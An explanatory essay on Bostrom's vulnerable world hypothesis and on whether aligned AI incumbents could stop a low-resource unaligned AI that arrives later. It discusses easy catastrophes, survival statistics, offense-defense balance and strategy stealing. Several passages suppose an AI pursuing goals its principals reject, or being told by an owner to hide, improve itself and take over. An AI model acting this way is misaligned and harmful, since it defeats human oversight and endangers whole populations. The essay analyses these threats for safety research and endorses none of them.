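# The vulnerable world hypothesis and unaligned AI that arrives after aligned AI

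## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis say?

Suppose the first very capable artificial intelligences (AIs) do what the people responsible for them intend, and these people and their AIs come to hold most of the world's money, computing power and weapons. Later, another AI appears with very few resources and goals its makers never intended. The question is whether it could bring down civilization with so few resources.

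In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether some future invention might by default destroy any civilization that makes it. The answer depends on how easy it can become to cause destruction. Other writers had raised the possibility earlier, but the scientist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), knew of no earlier in-depth analysis. Bostrom was thinking of people with dangerous tools and mentioned AI as a danger only in passing, but his concepts apply fairly well to AI with some adjustments.

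### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. A black ball could also be a scientific idea, an ideology or a way of organizing people, since Bostrom counts these as technology.

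Bostrom points out a flaw in the urn metaphor. If no one can predict anything about a ball's colour before drawing it, trying to draw the safe ones first makes no sense. He therefore suggests that the balls also differ in texture, which gives a clue to their colour. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors, all reaching in at once.

Bostrom rewrites the history of the atomic bomb to show what a black ball might be like. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard, and on a walk afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later established that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom changes only this fact, supposing instead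 that a piece of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard sees that the discovery has to stay secret, but he can't ensure this alone because other physicists will make it too. Few will stop publishing if he asks without giving a reason, and giving the reason would tell more people the secret. So he recruits Albert Einstein, and the two write to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. The real government went on to build the bomb, but the government in the story bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories and has to keep the reason secret. University departments close, and some of the physicists who lost their jobs guess why. Employees leak the secret, spies carry it abroad, and scientists in other countries discover it independently.

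The remaining option is to control the materials, but no government can get rid of all metal. After a few cities are destroyed, it might ban glass-making and seize batteries, but old panes and hidden batteries would still be within easy reach of nihilists, extortionists and people who only want to see what happens. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the police may execute anyone who has banned objects. In the pessimistic ending, order collapses, and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. Even then, the knowledge survives, or somebody rediscovers it when physics research resumes.

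Nielsen adds a calculation that makes it look less inevitable that nuclear weapons would be hard to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, yet the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The obstacle was making the fissile material, which is hard because of facts of nature that nobody knew when Szilard took his walk.

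### The hypothesis and its terms

In short, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that makes devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Because of these two conditions, a world that stopped inventing, or changed how it polices and governs itself, might escape harm even if the hypothesis were true.

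Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three features. First, preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch people and step in reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. For example, murders still happen in well-run states. Second, global governance is limited. States have no dependable way to solve coordination problems with each other when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors care a good deal about money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

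Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which is 1.2 billion of today's eight billion people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts longer than a decade. He notes that, as a share of population, this death toll is more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, and that world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He deliberately sets the threshold well below extinction because he is asking whether life in the default condition could turn out badly enough to justify drastic changes to it, and most readers would agree that the loss of a billion people is bad enough.

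### Accidents, first strikes and slow damage

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types. Three of them do not depend on anyone with unusual motives.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who first use it devastate civilization by accident. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who have studied this put the chance at practically nothing, but Bostrom replies that such analyses can contain mistakes. For example, weapons scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which actually yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

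A Type-2a vulnerability arises when powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. In the "safe first strike" scenario, a nuclear power can destroy its rival's arsenal before the rival can retaliate. Even if neither side wants war, each has a reason to strike first because it fears that the other will strike out of the same fear. Bostrom mentions in a note that a race to build superintelligent machines could have this structure, where the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless.

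In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each add a little to the damage. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the same emissions as in the real world heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. No driver or electricity user can cause devastation alone, but nearly all of them have a reason to contribute because driving and using electricity are convenient.

### When destruction becomes easy

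Type-1, the "easy nukes" case, is the most relevant to a newcomer with few resources. In this case, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A first strike might tempt ordinary leaders, whereas only a person with very odd values would blow up a city for its own sake. But when enough people have the means, some of them will have those values. Bostrom lists motives including ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity.

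He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter. One in a million among 8 billion people is 8,000. Suppose that each of them tries to destroy a city and that one in twenty succeeds (the success rate is an assumption for the sake of the sum, and does not come from Bostrom):

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/20 = 400 cities

These 400 people need not know of one another, and none of them has to be able to devastate civilization alone. Even together, their attacks might not cross Bostrom's threshold. To reach 1.2 billion deaths, the attacks would have to kill an average of three million people each, and most cities have fewer inhabitants than that. The attacks are more likely to meet the economic half of the definition, because survivors would flee the remaining cities and trade would collapse. The number of attacks also depends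 heavily on the share of people willing to carry one out. If that share is one in a hundred million, the same calculation gives four destroyed cities, which would be appalling but far short of devastation.

The more harm a single use of a technology does, the harder the technology can be to make and still create a civilizational vulnerability. Bostrom illustrates this with two further scenarios. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not quite amount to a civilizational vulnerability, because most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that can kill billions in a single release, which does count as a vulnerability. He thinks that if one success were enough to end civilization, it would probably end within a few years.

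Suppose 100 such teams each make an attempt, with a 5 per cent chance of success. In the nuclear case, the expected result is five small explosions. The biological case depends on the chance that at least one team succeeds, which is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. This assumes the attempts are independent, and the figure would be lower if the police learned from the first few teams how to catch the rest. Under Bostrom's rule, a Type-1 vulnerability exists when it is either extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. An easy catastrophe, meaning a route to civilizational devastation that a small actor with few resources could complete more or less alone, is closer to the second case.

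For the same reason, reducing the apocalyptic residual would help less than one might expect. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version of the argument for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe point out that halving the residual would not halve the risk, since in many cases one person could do all the damage. In the original paper, Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, one that lets an average person kill at least a million people is about as likely to stop at a million as at ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That range spans nearly four factors of ten. If the residual were halved, each remaining person would have to be able to kill twice as many people to cause the same harm. Doubling is only 0.3 of a factor of ten on a logarithmic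 scale, or roughly 8 per cent of the range, which fits his estimate.

### How a vulnerability opens and closes

Vulnerabilities have a beginning and sometimes an end. In "easy nukes", the vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the easy method. It ends when a technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when civilization loses the ability to produce the explosions. Losing that ability may not be enough, because existing bombs could outlast the industry that made them. If no protective technology is possible and civilization does not regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom suspects that there may be no such protection against nuclear weapons.

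A vulnerability is stabilized when people have changed the semi-anarchic default condition enough to prevent the catastrophe, even though the dangerous method still works and no technical defence exists. Bostrom considers four ways to do this. He calls a general halt to technological development hardly realistic, and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. He expects little from changing human motives. The other two are much stronger preventive policing, which in its full form would mean watching everyone all the time, and much stronger global governance, possibly up to a world government. Policing is the main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities, but it does not help much with Type-2a, where the danger comes from the states that run the police.

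Both remedies could come too late. A surveillance system takes many years to build, and international agreements can take decades, but a biology paper and a blog post explaining how to misuse it could appear within the same week. Bostrom writes that in a bad case, the warning might be hours or days. He therefore recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first or, failing that, soon after the danger. Even a month's delay in a dangerous discovery helps when each month without a defence carries its own risk. This approach would not help against a vulnerability for which no adequate defence will ever exist.

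### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen approves of this because a question can be worth asking before anyone can answer it. He also proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis. This is the idea that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its own extinction near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He treats the two hypotheses as the ends of a continuum.

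The conclusion about remedies is just as limited. Bostrom offers a pro tanto reason, one that counts in favour of something without settling whether to do it. The possibility of a vulnerable world is a reason to want stronger policing and global governance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom lists the opposing dangers of tyranny and of a single world authority going wrong, but declines to weigh them. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that anyone looking for unappreciated benefits of governance should look for unappreciated harms as well. The objection is fair, and it is a good reason not to read the paper as a case for building a surveillance state.

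### Putting an AI in the place of the small actor

In the opening scenario, an AI is aligned if it pursues what its legitimate principals (the people entitled to direct it) intend. An unaligned AI pursues goals that those people did not intend and would reject. The incumbents are the aligned AIs that came first, together with the people and institutions that direct them. The latecomer is the unaligned AI that arrives later with far fewer resources.

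Bostrom's definitions do not fit a latecomer exactly. His third feature is a "recognizably human" spread of motives, and his apocalyptic residual consists of people. Nielsen remarks that it may be unclear what words such as "governance" or "diverse motivations" mean for beings very unlike humans. In the calculation above, 8,000 people were willing to act, so it hardly mattered that most of them failed. A single latecomer does not have those numbers. Unless it can copy itself widely, it needs something like "moderately easy bio-doom", where one success is enough.

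However, there may be more than one latecomer. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd imagines that researchers have learned to build AIs that reliably do what their users want, and that nobody stops others from building more. As the number of AIs able to improve themselves grows, he asks how long it will be until some owner tells one to hide, improve itself and take over. The cause is different here, because the AI is obeying a human with bad aims. But the argument about the residual starts to apply again as these systems multiply, since even if each is unlikely to be used this way, with enough of them one probably will be.

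Whether the incumbents could stop such an attempt depends partly on the offense-defense balance, a term from security studies. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), which analyses aligned AIs defending against hostile ones, uses the term for the question of whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage. The balance can also be expressed as how much a defender must spend or achieve to cancel a given effort by an attacker. If the incumbents have a thousand times the latecomer's resources, they can easily afford to defend themselves when each dollar of attack takes ten dollars of defence to cancel, but not when it takes ten thousand. The paper gives one reason why defence might require more than attack, which is that a defender has to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one of them. It finds that the balance varies between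 domains and remains uncertain overall, so the threat might persist even after researchers had solved alignment.

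## Is there good reason to think that easy catastrophes exist?

Nobody has found an easy catastrophe yet, as Nielsen acknowledges in *ASI existential risk* (2025), an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI). The case that easy catastrophes exist is therefore indirect, and rests on how little anyone knows about what science will uncover. Sceptics point to people who tried to cause mass destruction and failed.

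### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen calls such technologies "recipes for ruin", meaning simple recipes that almost nobody could govern and that could end humanity, or at least do catastrophic damage. He had already discussed them in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), largely before he read Bostrom's paper.

The worry is older than either writer's work. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might require little more than knowledge. He was especially worried that the products of all three might copy themselves, because a single accident or attack could then keep growing without further effort from whoever began it. He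 wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

Joy's and Nielsen's arguments require only that no known law of nature keeps destruction expensive. Even atomic bombs became far cheaper after the Manhattan Project. From a Brookings estimate for the American B83 bomb, Nielsen calculates a cost of about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, including development and testing. An organism that spreads copies itself at no cost to the attacker. Nielsen mentions mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, as one candidate.

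Experts may also fail to see a danger until the relevant science exists. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen has some sympathy for him, since without nuclear physics it seems absurd that bringing two inert lumps of material together quickly could destroy a city.

Nielsen imagines a civilization that lives with such a danger without suspecting it. Its planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated with magnesium oxide. The inhabitants have hardly ever seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary ones. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so anyone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark might set off a fire that crossed the planet. The inhabitants would find this implausible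 until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, after which starting the fire would be trivial. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example doesn't need to be exact to show how such a danger could go unnoticed.

The same spark would do nothing on a planet with ordinary sand, so whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on the surroundings as well as on the laws of physics. Likewise, whether a new germ causes a pandemic depends partly on the immunity of the people it reaches. Defenders can therefore sometimes remove a danger by changing the surroundings.

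Many possibilities also lie between the real atomic bomb and Bostrom's version made of glass, metal and a battery. Suppose that bombs could have been made from unenriched uranium. Governments would have lost their best means of control, which relies on enrichment plants being expensive and hard to hide. But uranium is much scarcer than glass, and governments could still have guarded the mines and banned private sales. Most of the bombs would probably have belonged to states, and poorer states would have lacked long-range missiles to carry them. Some civil wars might have turned nuclear, and a few great powers might have policed everyone else harshly. That world would have been far worse than the real one, but it might never have reached Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

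The real world may be closer to this case than it seems. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said he knew a way to make a bomb that was "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". The main remaining barrier is obtaining fissile material.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable, because there are many degrees of danger. He still thinks it "very likely" that superintelligent AI would find recipes for ruin. He also says that people's intuitions about this depend heavily on their professional background, and that a few examples rarely change them. His own judgment is an informed intuition rather than a calculation, and a sceptic with a different background could reasonably have a different one.

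### What survival so far can show

Humanity's survival through a huge number of discoveries is less reassuring than it seems, because if one of them had killed everyone, no one would be left to observe it.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković illustrates the problem with a toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period and Q the chance that humans come through it. Among all the possible histories that still contain humans at the end, the share with a catastrophe in their past is:

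PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. Survivors who treated their own past as a fair sample would put the danger at 9 per cent when the true figure was 50. Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom later gave the effect its usual name in *Anthropic shadow* (*Risk Analysis*, 2010).

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) agrees that nobody could discover a catastrophe in their own past that killed everyone, but denies that this biases what people infer from the historical record. Suppose, for example, that someone gives even odds to two views, one on which civilization has faced a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year since 1945 and one on which the chance has been 0.01 per cent. Civilization had about a 44 per cent chance of lasting 81 years at the higher risk and a 99 per cent chance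 at the lower. The probability of the higher-risk view drops from 50 to about 31 per cent if survival counts as evidence, but stays at 50 if survival doesn't count because only survivors can do the calculation.

There is a good case for counting our survival as evidence that the danger is small. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after a large firing squad has fired at him. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Even if one rejects this argument and holds that the selection effect stops survival from being reassuring, survival is still not evidence that the danger is large. In the calculation, the selection effect returns the probability to 50 per cent and no higher.

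Turchin (2022) argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that if survivors underestimate natural risks, a natural catastrophe that would sterilize the Earth may be long overdue, and surprisingly small human actions might trigger it. Such a catastrophe would be easy to cause, but the argument depends on the bias that Thomas disputes.

The selection effect is also much weaker for civilizational devastation. An event that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave 85 per cent alive to record it, and no invention has yet caused one. Near misses also leave witnesses. Nielsen names Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, who he says each prevented a full nuclear exchange. The record so far is therefore evidence about the risk of such devastation, and it is partly reassuring.

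The record's bigger weakness is that it covers only technologies people have already had. Some people argue that if a terrible process were easy to start, it would have started by chance long ago. They apply this to ice-nine, the fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. Nielsen replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction of the arrangements have occurred by chance in billions of years. Someone who understood water could go straight to the dangerous ones.

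For the same reason, evidence about nature does not settle whether easy catastrophes exist. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed an upper limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes, using an argument that avoids the selection effect. If such catastrophes were common, observers would mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, whereas the Earth formed rather late. But this limit applies only to catastrophes that have nothing to do with human activity, so it is not evidence about what a new laboratory technique might do.

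### If many people could end civilization

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asks how long a civilization lasts once many of its members have the means to end it. John Sotos is a physician, and his model has only two inputs. E is the number of entities (people, groups or states) that control such a means, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The probability that civilization is still going after y years is:

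C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

When P is small, the time by which civilization has a 50 per cent chance of having ended is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

If a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using the technology, E × P is 0.001. The expected rate is then about one use every thousand years, and the median survival time is 0.7/0.001, or 700 years. The chance that civilization ends within the first ten years is about 1 per cent. If the number of capable people grows by 2 per cent a year, the median falls to about 135 years under Sotos's formula for growth.

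To roughly estimate E, he counted the people who wrote scientific articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million names, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more publications. He concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms. The count shows how many people might be able to use an easy method if someone discovered one, but it isn't evidence that such a method exists.

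Sotos's model as a whole gives the consequences of an easy catastrophe but can't establish that one exists. It assumes that everyone acts independently, that the technology never fails and that its first use ends civilization. E is the number of actors who can both make the weapon and deliver it. Sotos estimates that E is about two for today's nuclear arsenals, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. If there are no easy catastrophes, E may stay close to two.

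Sotos would also count machine intelligences in E if they had the means. An AI latecomer would add only one to E, but its P might be much higher than a typical person's. Sotos points out that if a single capable entity is certain to act, the survival time is zero, however peaceful everyone else is.

He suggests that his model might explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. With a million capable entities and the same P as before, only one civilization in 10²⁴ would last 56,000 years. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) puts the typical lifespan at no more than about 5,000 years, based on the absence of contact and optimistic assumptions about how readily intelligent life arises. But if intelligent life is rare, civilizations could last much longer and astronomers would still find none, so the absence of contact is weak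 evidence for easy catastrophes.

### What faster research does to the odds

Suppose that each major discovery has a 0.1 per cent chance of making an easy catastrophe possible, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n discoveries does so is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5 per cent for 100 discoveries and 63 per cent for 1,000. The 0.1 per cent is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the true figure and there is no agreed definition of a major discovery.

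Nielsen expects superintelligent AI to find unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster, perhaps more. At ten major discoveries a year, the first thousand take a century. If AI made research ten times faster, they would take ten years. This would leave less time to respond to each discovery, even though no single discovery would be more dangerous. Many defences require laws, new buildings or cooperation between governments, which may not speed up as much as research does. But faster research would also produce protective discoveries sooner.

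The assumption that discoveries are independent is doubtful. Bostrom suggests imagining elastic bands between some of the balls in the urn, so that pulling out one drags others with it. Dangerous discoveries might then arrive in clusters. For a given average number of dangerous discoveries, clustering makes it less likely that any occur, but if they do, defenders may have to deal with several at once.

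A further difficulty is that the discoveries may share an unknown danger level. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that easy catastrophes are impossible and a 10 per cent chance that each discovery carries a 1 per cent risk. The average risk for the first discovery is again 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one dangerous discovery in 1,000 is now about 10 per cent instead of 63 per cent, because there is probably nothing dangerous to find. In this version, a run of safe discoveries is also evidence that easy catastrophes are impossible. After 100 safe discoveries, the probability that they are possible falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

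This is some reason for scepticism. But the calculation also assumes that the risk per discovery stays constant. That risk might rise as science gives people more control over matter and living things, so a hundred safe discoveries in the nineteenth century are weak evidence that the next hundred will be safe.

### Those who tried

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in 1987, is probably the best historical evidence against easy catastrophes. By the mid-1990s it had recruited more than 10,000 people, some of them trained in science and technology. Its leaders at first only predicted the apocalypse, but after they failed to win political power in 1990 they set out to bring it about. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. According to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough sarin,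 a nerve agent, to kill more than four million people. Yet the cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands.

Sceptics can reasonably point out that a group with money, scientists and the will to end the world came nowhere near doing so. Delivering a lethal substance to millions of people is evidently much harder than obtaining it. A small group also has to hide its work, keep its members loyal and correct its mistakes without outside help.

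Nielsen replies that most apocalyptic groups have been incompetent, and that advanced AI could supply the competence they lacked. Aum also shows that the apocalyptic residual exists, and Bostrom adds that Al-Qaeda, like Aum, sought nuclear and biological weapons. Two failures are a small sample, since two attempts with a 5 per cent chance of success each would both fail about 90 per cent of the time. Aum's failure is strong evidence that causing devastation was not easy in the 1990s, but much weaker evidence that it would be hard with a future technology or for a more capable attacker.

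The scarcity of attempts is also less reassuring than it seems. Suppose that none of the 180,000 experienced authors in Sotos's count tried to end civilization over 20 years, giving 3.6 million person-years without an attempt. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as three in 3.6 million, or about one in 1.2 million per person each year. With a million capable people, that would mean nearly one attempt a year. The real rate may be far lower, but this many person-years without an attempt isn't enough to establish that.

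### Defences that came later

Another argument against easy catastrophes is that people usually find ways to live with dangerous inventions. Nielsen accepts that for every asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems institutions largely overcame. Fire is an encouraging case because it is easy to start, yet societies cope with it mainly through building materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades rather than safeguards on matches. But as of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

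People can learn from early problems only if they can recover from them. City fires taught people how to build safer cities, but civilization may not get a second chance after an attack that devastates it. Nuclear weapons are also a poor example of defence catching up with attack, because countries have relied on deterrence and control of fissile material. Neither would help if an undeterrable group could build a bomb from common materials.

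Sotos gives several reasons why a defence might not remove the danger for long. There may be many methods of attack, each needing its own countermeasure, so that a new weakness appears as soon as the last one is fixed. A defence also has to reach the people who need it, and somebody has to decide in time to use it. Sotos calls these reasons necessarily speculative, and they do not show that defence will fail.

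### Evidence that is hard to get

Sceptics object more generally that no observation could refute the vulnerable world hypothesis. Even after a thousand harmless discoveries, a believer can say that the black ball is still in the urn. Nielsen agrees that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it covers all possible future technologies. Even a cheap device that wiped out humanity would not prove that such an outcome had been nearly inevitable.

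However, the opposite view has the same problem, since nobody can examine every future technology to confirm that all of them are manageable. Narrower claims are easier to test, such as whether a particular technique will let a small team cause a given amount of harm within ten years. Policies with serious downsides should be based on such claims where possible, because the general hypothesis doesn't specify a technology or a date.

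The philosopher David Thorstad, a prominent sceptic who writes the blog *Reflective Altruism*, explains why he thinks people have overestimated existential risks in *#18 David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical. He is among those who find the evidence for extreme biological risk thin. The evidence is hard to assess partly because people who believe they know of a dangerous method have good reason not to publish it. Nielsen left a section on specific pandemic agents out of the published version of his 2026 talk, and admitted that critics can call a discussion too vague without such details and irresponsible with them. Secrecy may be wise, but outsiders can't check a withheld argument, so they should not treat it as a strong one.

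Existential risk is also a stricter standard than Bostrom's threshold, because it requires the permanent destruction of humanity's future, or something close to it. Someone can doubt that any small group could kill everyone and still think that one might kill a billion people. Doubts about extinction therefore weaken the case for easy catastrophes less than they seem to.

### Would defence win in the end?

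Even if attackers have the advantage for a while, defenders might gain it permanently at what Bostrom calls technological maturity, when economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. He leaves open the possibility that attackers keep the advantage even then.

Physics gives some reason for concern. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases tens of millions of times more energy than it takes to pull an atom out of a solid, so no ordinary material, however well designed, could withstand a nuclear explosion at close range. But people can stay far from the bomb, spread out, or stop anyone from building it. Sotos treats a civilization on several planets as several civilizations, because a single attack need not end them all. Spreading across planets does little to help the planet under attack, however.

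If the number of possible attacks is finite, defenders might eventually counter all of them. Sotos imagines a million different biological attacks, each of which takes a year to counter, so countering them one at a time would take a million years. If AIs could develop each defence in a day and work on a thousand at a time, they would need less than three years, plus the time to put the defences in place. Nobody knows how many attacks are possible, whether new technology would keep adding more, or whether every one has a defence. If even one easy attack has no defence, the only protection is to stop anyone from attempting it.

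## Why might aligned AIs that came first be able to hold off a latecomer?

Even if some catastrophes are easy to cause, a latecomer would have to cause one in a world that the incumbents largely control. With 99 times the latecomer's computing power, the incumbents could run 99 times as many copies of an equally capable AI, so each copy planning an attack might face 99 working on defence. They could buy equipment and hire people openly, while the latecomer would have to hide or pose as a legitimate customer. otto.barten and Martin mention two further advantages, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Police can search buildings, banks can freeze accounts, and the owners of hijacked computers can switch them off.

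The incumbents would also have had time to prepare before the latecomer existed, and they would know their own systems from the inside. In *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* (2025), Miessler expects this kind of knowledge to eventually give defenders of company networks the advantage, but only after three to five years in which attackers are ahead. He is writing about ordinary hacking, where a company can survive several years at a disadvantage.

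It might also help if aligned AIs ran most of the economy, because a latecomer would then have fewer ways to earn money. otto.barten and Martin are doubtful, because law-abiding AIs can't crowd a latecomer out of theft, which is often very profitable, and it might need little money anyway.

### Copying whatever the latecomer does

A latecomer with fewer resources could still win if it found a much better way to use them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses one answer to this problem in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence consists of things like money, computers and political power, which people can use for whatever they later decide they want. People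 need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas the AI may have a fixed goal from the start.

"Stealing" here means imitating. The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such strategy.

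Christiano took the argument about shares from Jessica Taylor. Suppose that unaligned AI holds 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans hold 99 per cent. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and every group does what the AI does. There are now 100 equal players using the same strategy, so none of them should expect to do better than the others. If the AI's expected share of influence is a, then:

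a + 99a ≤ 1, so a ≤ 1/100

The humans should therefore end up with about 99 per cent. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, Taylor proves this for games in which every player chooses an action and the rules divide one unit of influence among them, treating all players alike and giving no one a negative share. A coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can then secure at least that fraction of the influence in expectation, even if it does not know important facts about its environment. In the example, k is 100.

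The 99 groups don't have to coordinate with one another. Each needs only as much internal coordination as the AI has. This helps because, as Taylor notes, a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so the majority may be unable to keep a common plan secret.

In some games a majority can win much more than its share. Suppose the whole prize is divided among the players who picked the most popular of 1,000 numbers. If a majority secretly agrees on a random number, each outsider has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. But a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no coalition can count on more than the theorem gives it, and a modest majority can even lose. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar to everyone in the smaller one. Two people who agree to choose different colours always come out ahead of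 the other three. If a sixth player joins the three, they can form two pairs that also choose different colours. Each colour then has three players, and nobody pays. Incumbents with 99 per cent of the resources are safer than a modest majority because they can form many groups the size of their opponent.

### The premise that an easy catastrophe breaks

To apply Taylor's result to the incumbents, one has to accept several premises:

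1. The incumbents hold 99 per cent of the resources, and their AIs are aligned and about as capable as the latecomer.
2. What a group gains depends on its resources and its actions, and not on who belongs to it.
3. The incumbents know what the latecomer is doing and can do the equivalent themselves, in time for it to matter.
4. The incumbents want the kind of influence that they would gain by copying.
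5. The total is fixed, so the only thing anyone can change is how it is divided.

Taylor regards copying the latecomer as a major difficulty. The best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as a group's location, so the incumbents would have to work out the general method behind the latecomer's actions and apply it to their own situation. The players in Taylor's games also act at the same time, whereas in reality a latecomer could strike before anyone knew it existed, and by then it might be too late to copy it.

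If a catastrophe is easy to cause, the premise that total wealth is fixed no longer holds. Suppose the world's 100 units of wealth are split equally among 99 incumbent groups and one latecomer. If the latecomer finds a way to double its wealth, the incumbents copy it and keep their share. If the latecomer instead uses an easy way to destroy 90 per cent of everyone else's wealth, and the incumbents then do the same to the latecomer, total wealth falls from 100 units to 10.

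| | Incumbents hold | Latecomer holds | Incumbents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| Everyone doubles their wealth | 198 | 2 | 99% |
| Latecomer destroys 90% of the incumbents' wealth | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |
| Incumbents destroy 90% of the latecomer's wealth | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99% |

In the last row, the incumbents have the full share that Taylor's argument predicts, but they have lost nine-tenths of what they owned. Incumbents can cancel a latecomer's advantage in earning or building by copying its strategy, but copying an attack doesn't undo the destruction. The latecomer still holds only 9 per cent after its attack, so even if it killed a great many people, the incumbents might well win any conflict that followed.

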